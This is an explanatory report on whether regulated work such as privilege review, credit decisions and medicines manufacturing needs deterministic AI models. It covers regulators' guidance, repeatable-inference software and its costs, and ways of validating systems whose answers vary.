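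With a deterministic model, one run on each version of an email is enough to show whether an edit changes the score, because nothing else differs between the runs. With a sampled assistant, a different answer might be due to the edit or to chance. Suppose the assistant calls the original email privileged in 60% of runs and the edited one in 50%. By a standard calculation, an expert would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

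A replay also needs a complete record of the original run, as Scilife, a software vendor, points out in its guide to the draft. The replay is still useful when such a record exists. The record establishes what the system answered if the reviewer trusts it, and a matching replay gives the reviewer a reason to do so. The edited versions also provide information that no record of a single run contains.

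### Treating like cases alike

If two people apply for the same loan on the same day with identical files, and a sampled system approves one and refuses the other, the lender can't point to anything about the second applicant that explains the refusal. A lottery can be a fair way to choose between equal claims, such as when a school has too few places, but the organizers normally announce that they are using one.

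Sampling also gives staff some control over the result. If the system approves a borderline application in 40% of runs, a loan officer who wants to help a friend can run it five times, with a 92% chance of getting at least one approval. An officer who dislikes an applicant can rerun it until it rejects the application. A deterministic system gives the same answer on every run, although the officer could still alter the inputs.

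The argument is weaker than the example suggests, because identical files are rare and sampled models vary mostly on close calls. A deterministic model also treats very similar people differently. With a threshold of 0.500, it approves an applicant who scores 0.501 and refuses one who scores 0.499. But the lender can trace that difference to something in the files and decide whether it should count.

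Consistency can also make an unfair model worse for the people it misjudges. If a deterministic model gives too low a score to everyone with a certain work history, those near the threshold will be refused every time they apply with the same file. The draft's remedy is to divide the test data into subgroups, which may have separate acceptance criteria. For PIC/S these would be factory sites, types of equipment or kinds of defect, but a lender could test groups of applicants in the same way. Such tests find an unfair pattern only if someone has defined the right group.

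### Stable reasons for refusing credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to a written statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses credit, closes an account or makes its terms worse. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the statement must give the principal reasons. A lender can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low.

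The stated reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", according to the official interpretation from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful. A lender that used a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the statement must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

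A simple fixed classifier makes this easy. Suppose a lender's model starts at 1.2, subtracts 0.6 for each recent missed payment, subtracts 0.05 for each percentage point by which debt payments exceed 30% of income, and subtracts 0.3 for less than a year in the current job. An applicant has missed two payments, spends 50% of income on debt and started a new job six months ago:

$$z = 1.2 - 1.2 - 1.0 - 0.3 = -1.3$$

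The score is 0.21, so the lender refuses the loan. The reasons, in order of their effect on the score, are missed payments, debt and time in the job. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same reasons in the same order.

A copilot might refuse the same applicant on every run but cite missed payments as the reason in one letter and a new job in the next. The flip rate would be zero because the decision never changes, yet the advice about what to fix would depend on the run. The lender could keep the letter from the run that produced the decision, but it would still have to show that the letter gives the factors that determined the model's output. A language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may sound convincing without matching the computation that led to the refusal.

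A deterministic model can still make decisions whose reasons are difficult or impossible to identify. A large neural network, for example, can refuse the same applicant every time without anyone being able to name the main reasons. The CFPB addressed such "black-box" models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It took the view that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is.

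The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circular had interpreted the act and Regulation B, and both remain in force after its withdrawal. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, so they need a model they can explain. This is a separate requirement from having a model that gives the same output for the same input, though the simple classifier meets both.

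### Bank guidance that covers classifiers but not copilots

US bank regulators provide a more practical argument for fixed models, which is that banks already know how to validate them. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It replaced SR 11-7, the guidance in use since 2011. The new guidance covers statistical models and AI, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can carry out tasks by itself) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

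SR 26-2 gives banks a recognised way to check a credit classifier. Validators first examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. They then compare its predictions with real outcomes, checking for instance whether about 5% of the borrowers with a predicted default risk of 5% defaulted. The bank continues to monitor the model after it enters use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

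SR 26-2 is looser than the 2011 guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that the 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, while the new one sets no timetable. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable in itself, and banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

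A bank that uses a copilot is also subject to oversight. The Federal Reserve expects banks to use their general risk management and governance to choose controls for any tool outside the guidance, and Sullivan & Cromwell likewise conclude that generative AI is not exempt. But the bank has to decide for itself what testing is adequate and then persuade an examiner, so a cautious compliance officer may well prefer the classifier.

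SR 26-2 does not endorse determinism. The regulators excluded generative AI because it is new and changing fast, and they did not mention varying answers as a reason. Their definition of a model does not require fixed parameters or identical outputs, so the US guidance covers a classifier that keeps learning from new loans. The EU draft, by contrast, would bar a comparable model from critical work in a medicines factory.

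The regulators said in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They appear not to have done so by early December 2026. They did open a separate consultation on how banks manage the risks of outside suppliers. The OCC listed it in September, and the regulators extended the comment period in November, according to Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

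The gap for copilots has since narrowed. On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework for examiners evaluating banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The announcement, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), says the framework covers AI in normal business, including credit decisions. The OCC says it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the rest. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's summary, says banks may adapt the principles of model validation to systems whose answers vary or whose vendors keep updating them. It also stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks.

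The OCC also suggests judging risk by the consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. That program could be deterministic, which is a serious problem for a policy that uses determinism as its main test of what to allow, although a bank could also apply the OCC's criteria.

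Some officials want a firmer approach. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal regulators had left agentic AI out of their guidance that year, and that a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach.

### How far the law requires determinism

None of the US credit and banking rules described above requires a deterministic model as such. Credit law requires accurate reasons whatever technology the lender uses, and the banking documents are guidance. The EU draft would come much closer to a direct requirement, but only for critical uses in medicines manufacturing and only if the final version keeps the present wording. Court rules on evidence are a separate matter. An organisation that allows only deterministic models is therefore usually going further than the law requires. It may have good reasons,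 especially if it expects to defend many individual decisions, but it can't truthfully tell its staff that regulators have banned all other models.

### When a fixed model goes stale

The most obvious objection to a fixed model is that it doesn't adapt when the world changes. A credit classifier trained before a large local employer closed may keep counting a long career there as a sign of low risk. People may also start to borrow through new kinds of loan that don't appear in the model's input data. The model's error rate would then rise, even though it would still give the same output for the same input.

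PIC/S wants manufacturers to check regularly whether a model's performance has changed, for example because the lighting over the production line has deteriorated, and whether new inputs still resemble those the model was meant for. The Federal Reserve lists changes in products, clients and market conditions among the reasons for monitoring, and says a model may need adjusting or rebuilding if it no longer performs as expected.

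Lenders often measure such changes with the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band when the model was tested ($e_i$) with the share now ($a_i$):

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose 20% of applicants used to have low scores, 50% medium and 30% high, and the shares are now 35%, 45% and 20%. The population stability index for this shift is about 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.1 deserves a closer look, and anything above 0.25 indicates a major shift. A fixed model makes this figure easier to interpret. If the scores shift while the model and its software stay the same, the applicants or the data about them must have changed. With a hosted model, the vendor might also have changed the model or its software.

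The index stays near zero if the same kinds of people apply but more of them default, because their scores don't change. The lender will discover the problem only by comparing predictions with repayments, which can take months or years. Until then, the model makes the same mistake on every similar application.

When the lender finds a problem, it can train and test a new version, record the decision to replace the old one, and keep the old one. It can then rerun an application refused in 2025 on the model used at the time, even if it has replaced that model twice since. Two identical applicants may get different answers before and after an update, but the lender can identify which change caused the difference. This process takes time, since each new version needs fresh data and another round of testing.

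Going out of date is a problem for any static model, including a language model with frozen weights, and sampling answers doesn't fix it. A copilot can partly compensate by looking up recent documents, and a classifier by looking up some of its inputs.

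## The case for making large language models repeatable

A fixed classifier is useful in a dispute largely because someone can run it again and get the same result. Many engineers who build the software that runs language models argue that a large model can offer the same advantage. They say answers vary because of how servers process requests, and that model size has little to do with it. If they are right, an organisation could keep the stronger model and still replay its decisions. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the "defeatism" of engineers who dismiss small numerical differences because language models are probabilistic.

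The Feynman experiment supports this view, because the model that repeated its text exactly had 235 billion parameters, far more than any small model.

The simplest way to make a model repeatable is to process one request at a time, so that no other request can affect the arithmetic. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that this greatly reduces the amount of text a server can generate. A law firm could replay one email this way, but the original run would also have to process one request at a time, and the firm may have 500,000 documents to review.

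### Fixing the order of addition

The batch-invariant routines in the Feynman experiment were kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote them for the three language model operations that involve long sums.

Normalisation is the easiest. Each token inside the model is a list of $d$ numbers, and the kernel rescales them using learned weights $w_i$:

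$$y_i = \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

Only the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token to one GPU core, which computes the whole sum. If there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several in turn. If there are fewer, the kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting the sums. This wastes little time because small batches finish quickly.

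In matrix multiplication, each core computes a rectangular block of the result, called a tile, and does every sum for that tile itself. The kernel must also use one tile size for all batches, because the GPU has different instructions for different tile sizes and these may add numbers in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab reported a speed loss of about 20% compared with Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on one matrix shape from an 8-billion-parameter model and found a 63% lower peak speed, partly because the kernels did not use newer hardware features.

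Attention is harder because the model must combine information from all the earlier tokens, and one core would take too long to process a long document. An ordinary kernel splits the text into as many pieces as it needs to keep the cores busy. It might cut 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the server is quiet and two pieces of 500 when it is busy. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the partial sums are the same whatever the load.

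The server must also split long prompts in consistent places. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once. By default, SGLang would process the first prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it split the second prompt would depend on the length of the first. In deterministic mode, SGLang splits prompts only at multiples of a fixed size, which is 2,048 tokens in this example.

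### Repeatable sampling

The same methods work at temperatures above zero if the random numbers are repeatable too. SGLang computes a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token from a seed that the user supplies, turns it into noise, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Suppose "privileged" has a raw score of 12.4 and "not" has 12.0, with a temperature of 1. If the seed produces 0.3 for "privileged" and 0.7 for "not", the totals are 12.21 and 13.03, and the model writes "not" every time it uses that seed. Across many seeds, it still writes "privileged" 60% of the time, as it would with ordinary sampling.

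A sampled answer can therefore be fully repeatable. However, if an opponent reruns the email with 100 other seeds, about 60 of them will give the opposite answer. The replay confirms what the system did, but the decision was still close.

If staff can change the model's random seed, they can try seeds until they get the answer they want. If the firm derives a seed from each document's number, identical copies of an email may get different verdicts. Choosing one seed before the review starts and using it throughout avoids both problems.

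### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Firms no longer need to write these kernels themselves, because SGLang and vLLM, another widely used server program for open models, both have a setting that turns them on. LMSYS tested SGLang on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. One group of prompts produced up to 18 different outputs in ordinary mode, but every test produced only one in deterministic mode.

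The vLLM mode is still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. An earlier version of the page listed support only for Nvidia's H100 generation or newer, but the mode now also supports older Nvidia GPUs and some from AMD and Intel. The developers have validated dozens of models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3.1.

Much of the demand for repeatability comes from AI training, where rounding differences between the program that generates text and the one that updates the weights can disrupt learning. This gives AI developers their own reason to maintain the software. vLLM lists debugging, training and testing as uses, but not audits or appeals.

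An independent test found that neither mode always gave repeatable results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while changing the batch size, the way the server divided the prompt, and how much stored work it reused. They also compared scores computed while generating a text with scores computed while reading the same text. They ran 784 comparisons for each set-up. With Llama-3.1-8B, both vLLM set-ups and one of the two SGLang set-ups matched every time. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four set-ups had mismatches in every category.

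One cause was that some of Gemma's layers attend only to recent tokens. Whether the attention kernel handled this limit depended on the longest text in the batch, so other requests again affected the arithmetic. The test compared raw scores, so many of these mismatches would not change a word. But a firm should not assume that a deterministic mode works for every model. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3.

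Qin and colleagues then built their own server program, Vosti, and used a computer to check a proof that scheduling and stored work cannot change its scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models of up to 31 billion parameters, but it runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. The proof assumes that the GPU compiler and hardware work as expected, and it covers only repeatability. The researchers point out that a program returning zero for everything would also be deterministic.

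### Using a different number of GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which divide each long sum among themselves. Changing the number of GPUs changes the grouping, even with batch-invariant kernels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this by always adding in pairs. Eight partial results, for example, always combine as

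$$((a+b)+(c+d)) + ((e+f)+(g+h))$$

One GPU can do the whole calculation, two can take half each, and four can take a pair each, without moving any brackets.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of GPU count and batch size, sampling with fixed seeds. Ordinary software produced an average of 12 different outputs per problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to about 8, and also using the paired sums reduced it to one. With this method, a firm could replay a decision made on four GPUs using just one GPU of the same type, provided the model fits on it.

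### What repeatability costs

Published figures are hard to compare because some give the extra time and others the loss of throughput (the text a server generates per second). A 36% loss of throughput means the same job takes 56% longer. The table gives every figure as extra time. It includes results from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested vLLM on three large models.

| Method | Tested by | Model | Extra time |
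|---|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant version | Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 112%, then 62% with faster attention |
| SGLang, two fastest set-ups | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | 24–46%, average 34% |
| SGLang | Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32–56% |
| Batch-invariant kernels with paired sums | Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | 22–63% |
| vLLM | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hy3 | Up to 285% |

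A document review that normally takes 10 hours would take about 13 at SGLang's average and over 38 in vLLM's worst case. Either time might be acceptable for a privilege review that runs overnight or over a weekend. The slowdown would matter more to a vendor serving millions of users, which would need far more GPUs to handle the same traffic.

### Faster methods

Several groups have tried to get identical outputs without slow kernels. Zhao and colleagues rely on the fact that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch if the batch size is fixed. Their system, CoRun, reads each prompt separately, then generates text in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. In one measurement on a batch of 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

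CoRun suits a large document review because real requests fill most of each batch. It is slow for a single request, but that matters little when replaying one email. The firm would have to record the batch size, since a replay with a different size, such as 128, could give a different answer. The evidence that outputs are identical is thin, as the researchers tested only 32 prompts per model and generated at most eight tokens for each.

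LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, generates text at full speed and checks it afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, the server recomputes them together in a fixed-size batch. This takes much less time than generating them, because the server already has the whole passage and doesn't have to wait for each token before starting the next. If every token matches, the server releases the passage. Otherwise it keeps the text up to the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token there, and regenerates the rest. Even when every request needed checking, the server regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

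LLM-42 lets users switch checking on for individual requests. When one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer, the server produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode and 931 with no guarantee. The law firm can't benefit much from this, because it doesn't know in May 2025 which emails the other side will challenge in November 2026, so it would have to switch checking on for all of them. With every request checked, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline tests.

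*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reduces the checking by looking only at near-ties. In tests on five models, changing the batch size altered only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, counting up to the first difference in each answer. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B on one mathematics test was 0.48%. At that rate, a 200-token answer has about a 62% chance of changing somewhere, if tokens change independently.

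MarginGate checks a token only if the gap between the top two scores is below a threshold. It restored identical outputs while checking 19% of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Qwen2.5-14B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning, needed checks on almost half of its tokens. Each threshold comes from tests on sample problems, so MarginGate could miss a change in a document unlike those samples. Checking every token is safer for a decision that may end up in court.

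### What to keep for a replay

Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only if the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs all stay the same. Vosti has similar limits. Replaying a real decision also depends on the text that reaches the model and on how the firm turns the reply into a decision.

| What to keep | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Weights, with a checksum | The model is a different one |
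| Tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens | The same email becomes different tokens |
| Prompt template, hidden instructions and date | The model receives a different question |
| Server program, libraries, compiler and deterministic settings | A new version adds numbers in a different order |
| GPU type and number of GPUs | Rounding changes |
| Number format, such as BF16 | Near-ties go the other way |
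| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | The model draws different tokens |
| Retrieval index and embedding model, plus the retrieved text | The model receives different documents |
| Rule that turns the reply into a decision | The same reply leads to a different result |

Most of these are files that a firm can archive together. The GPU is the hardest to keep, because a firm that expects challenges years later needs to own or rent the same type then. If it cannot, a more precise number format such as FP32 makes the same text more likely, but the tests by Yuan and colleagues showed that it does not guarantee it.

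The firm should also replay a sample of decisions soon after the review begins, while it can still find any setting missing from the archive.

### What providers let customers control

A firm that downloads a model's weights and runs the model on its own computers can control everything in the table, but it can't use models whose developers don't release the weights. A customer who sends requests to a hosted model through an API (an interface for other programs) controls only the prompt, the retrieved text and a few settings.

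OpenAI added a seed setting in November 2023. It promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" in a guide it has since archived, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). The setting is in beta and determinism is "not guaranteed", according to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its interfaces. OpenAI recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects, but a user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that Responses has no seed setting.

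OpenAI's replies can also include a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration of the server that ran the model. If the fingerprint has changed since the original decision, that may explain a different answer, but OpenAI's reference lists no setting for requesting the old configuration. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, a guide to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud service, warned that answers often varied even when both the seed and the fingerprint matched. Changes in batch size would explain this, since they can occur without a change in configuration.

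Microsoft also warned that answers are generally less repeatable when they are allowed to be longer. An API customer can therefore reduce variation by asking for a one-word verdict, although a reasoning model may still generate long hidden reasoning first.

Anthropic began refusing non-default temperatures only recently. In 2025, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted either a temperature or a value for top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many vendors' models, says Claude Fable 5.1 rejects changes to either setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists both as "ignored" for Claude Sonnet 5.

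A copilot customer usually has even less control, because they have no access to the seed, the temperature or the full prompt. The vendor may also change the model regularly, as OpenAI does with the one behind ChatGPT. The customer can save the question, the documents and the reply, but cannot replay the exchange exactly.

A vendor could offer repeatable answers. LLM-42 already lets users ask for a repeatable answer with a single setting, and Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels throughout its training software for DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI's reference lists no comparable setting. To support a replay after eighteen months, a vendor would also have to keep the old weights, software and type of GPU available, and charge enough to cover the cost.

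## The case for validating systems that vary

Making a large model's output repeatable takes extra computing time, and customers of most hosted models can't do it. Some people in regulated industries also think repeatability is the wrong goal. They want regulators to limit how often a system is wrong and how much harm its errors can do, and to accept varying answers within those limits. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is considering this approach for Annex 22, the draft rule that would keep LLMs out of critical work in medicines factories.

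### The European Medicines Agency reconsiders

The Annex 22 consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes EMA (2026) published after a February meeting with industry. At that meeting, trade associations asked for a more flexible rule that could allow generative AI even in critical applications if companies controlled the risks. The regulators replied that they had no position yet.

In its reply to the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the drafters to replace the restriction to fixed, deterministic models with a statement of what they would expect from other kinds. It also objected that the draft divides all uses into critical and non-critical when risk comes in degrees, and cited international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

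In O'Connell's interview *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of manufacturing inspectors, said the drafters were deciding whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic. They might instead ask how it affects product quality and patient safety, and how a manufacturer can reduce the risk.

An expert workshop followed on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day and a closed second day for the drafting group. The event's web page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), lists the questions for the experts. Several concern guardrails, which are automatic checks around a model. EMA wanted to know how reliably they catch invented data, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI however many checks are in place. It had invited academics and other regulators, but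 its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists industry associations as leaders of all six topics. The drafters therefore heard the open session's main presentations from bodies whose members would benefit from a looser rule.

EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, which Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, still described as forthcoming in mid-August. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting put publication in early 2027. Until then, the exclusion of LLMs remains the published position, and the drafters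 may keep it in the final text.

### Repeatable errors

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes in Pharmaceutical Online an AI tool that a drug company used to classify deviations (departures from normal factory procedure). The tool read each incident report, asked a few questions and proposed a risk level, and the quality team approved each proposal. A few months later, reviewers compared the results by site and noticed that one site had no deviations rated high-risk. The model had learned from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It looked for words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find them, even to some incidents that should have been rated high.

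Bhandari doesn't say whether the tool was deterministic. Either way, rerunning one report would probably have produced the same low rating, because the cause was missing training data. An auditor who relied on replays might have found the match reassuring. The reviewers found the error by comparing many results, which works equally well for a system whose answers vary. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

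Determinism doesn't make a measured error rate more certain. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) tested language models with greedy decoding, so repeated runs gave identical scores. The 95% confidence intervals were still about 6 percentage points either way on tests of 229 and 254 questions, and about 3 points or less on tests of 1,221 and 1,319. This uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. A company that tests a deterministic model twice on the same 229 questions learns nothing more about its accuracy from the second run, and would need more questions to narrow the interval.

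### How a single answer hides a close call

With greedy decoding, a model that gives "privileged" a 60% probability for one email and 99.9% for another labels both "privileged." A reviewer who sees only the label can't tell which email deserves a second look.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general objection to the work of Thinking Machines Lab. They argue that a language model computes a distribution over possible answers, and that an organisation that keeps one answer per prompt discards most of that information. They report that tests with a single deterministic answer understate rare but dangerous outputs and make models look too reliable, because a model that handles the standard wording of a request perfectly may fail when someone rephrases or reorders it.

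Repeated runs are better than a single test at finding rare outputs. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of runs, a single test will miss it 99% of the time, while 300 runs have a 95% chance of finding it. This matters mainly for systems that sample when in use. If the deployed system uses greedy decoding, it will not give the 1% answer to that prompt, apart from rounding effects, so a single test is accurate for that prompt. Rephrased requests are a danger for both kinds of system, and engineers can test a deterministic model on many phrasings too.

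Joshi and colleagues say that determinism "kills" several abilities of language models, a much stronger claim than their argument about testing requires. They also accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, regression tests (which check that an update has broken nothing) and some scientific audits. An appeal against an individual decision has a lot in common with an audit, so the two sides agree more about regulated work than the paper's title suggests.

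Instead of identical output, the paper proposes distributional reproducibility, meaning that each answer keeps appearing at the same frequency. A replay would then compare frequencies. Suppose that in May 2025 the law firm runs the purchasing manager's email 100 times and gets "privileged" 60 times. In November 2026 the opposing expert runs it another 100 times. A result of 55 or 66 could easily be due to chance. A result of 35 would be strong evidence that the model, the prompt or the retrieved documents had changed, since chance alone produces a gap of more than about 14 only one time in twenty.

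### What repeated sampling reveals

A deterministic system can also show that a decision was close. The small classifier's score of 0.57 shows that the email was near the threshold, and a language model used as a classifier outputs a probability too.

This stops working when a model writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written three paragraphs in favour of privilege, it may give "privileged" a probability of nearly 100%, although on another run it would have argued the opposite. The probability of a verdict $v$ for an input $x$ depends on every reasoning text $r$ that the model might have written:

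$$p(v \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(v \mid x, r)$$

No computer can add up all the possible texts, so engineers estimate the total by sampling many answers and counting the verdicts. They often summarise the counts as entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they split:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A 60–40 split between two verdicts has an entropy of 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, while a 95–5 split has 0.29. The firm could send every email with entropy above a chosen value to a senior lawyer.

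Agreement between runs doesn't show that the model is right. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) separates the randomness of text generation from two other sources of uncertainty, ambiguous input and gaps in the model's knowledge. It measures the effect of ambiguity by paraphrasing the question and the effect of knowledge gaps by comparing several versions of the model. Rerunning one prompt on one model mainly measures randomness. If the model has never learned that copying in an outside consultant can destroy privilege, it may answer "privileged" in all 100 runs.

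The share of runs also depends on the settings. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) points out that changing the temperature in effect means using a different language model. A lower temperature makes the runs agree more often, although the model knows no more about the email. The firm therefore has to compare the shares with emails whose correct status it knows. ISPE suggests the Brier score for this kind of check:

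$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the predicted probability that email $i$ is privileged, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 60% adds 0.16 to the sum if the email is privileged, while a prediction of 100% adds 1 if it isn't. A system that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, so a useful one must score lower.

Some evidence also suggests that measuring uncertainty doesn't require randomness. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) compared ways of choosing tokens and got the best uncertainty estimates on average from contrastive search, a deterministic method that avoids repetition. Its small-scale trials did not suggest that random methods help. But it used only two measures, both calculated from token probabilities, so it provides little evidence about counting verdicts across many runs. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) still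 compares several answers but generates them by beam search, which follows the most probable partial texts at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. If this works well for legal or medical questions, an organisation could have both a measure of uncertainty and a repeatable result.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can also improve the decision. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which voting over several sampled lines of reasoning produced large gains on mathematics problems. If a model is right about an email in 60% of runs, a majority of 5 runs is right 68% of the time and a majority of 25 runs is right 85% of the time. Voting also makes the decision more consistent. Two votes of 25 runs disagree 26% of the time, compared with 48% for two single runs. But if the model is right in only 40% of runs, voting makes the decision wrong more often and more consistently.

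### Factories already accept variable methods

Drug manufacturers have long relied on methods whose results vary. Drapeau gives the example of potency tests that use living cells, which never respond exactly the same way twice. Manufacturers set limits for such a test, check that it works properly before each use, and monitor its results.

The inspection of filled vials is an even closer comparison. Klimas's *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a personal opinion on ISPE's blog, points out that human inspectors miss defects and don't always reject the same vials. The industry handles this with Knapp testing, in which inspectors examine a set of good and defective vials many times and each vial gets a rejection probability. A vial rejected in 40 of 50 inspections scores 0.8. In the usual version, vials that score at least 0.7 are treated as ones that should be rejected,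 and an inspection machine passes if it rejects them at least as often on average as the inspectors did.

Klimas would treat a language model similarly. A manufacturer would choose difficult test cases, set limits on each kind of error according to the harm it could do, and retest the model at intervals, as it does with staff. The software around the model would still go through conventional validation. Klimas accepts that AI can fail more abruptly and systematically than people, and would consider keeping it out of irreversible decisions such as releasing a batch of medicine.

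A vial can fail in only a limited number of ways, though, and a test set of a few hundred vials can cover most of them. An assistant that investigates deviations receives free text about almost anything that can go wrong in a factory. The Knapp method shows that inspectors can accept a variable system, but a convincing test set for the assistant would be much harder to build.

Drapeau agrees that variation by itself isn't the main obstacle, and puts more weight on what manufacturers can't find out about LLMs. For example, the draft requires test data that played no part in training. A manufacturer can't show this for a model that a vendor trained on huge amounts of web text, because the manufacturer can't inspect that text. If the text included the test cases, a good score may reflect memory rather than ability. Making the model deterministic wouldn't solve this.

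### Random simulation in DNA evidence

Courts have also accepted software that uses random numbers. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations account for the evidence $E$:

$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(E \mid \text{the suspect did not contribute})}$$

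There are too many possible combinations of DNA profiles to check each one, so the programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves at random from one combination to another and spends more time on those that fit the data well. Two runs on the same sample normally give slightly different ratios.

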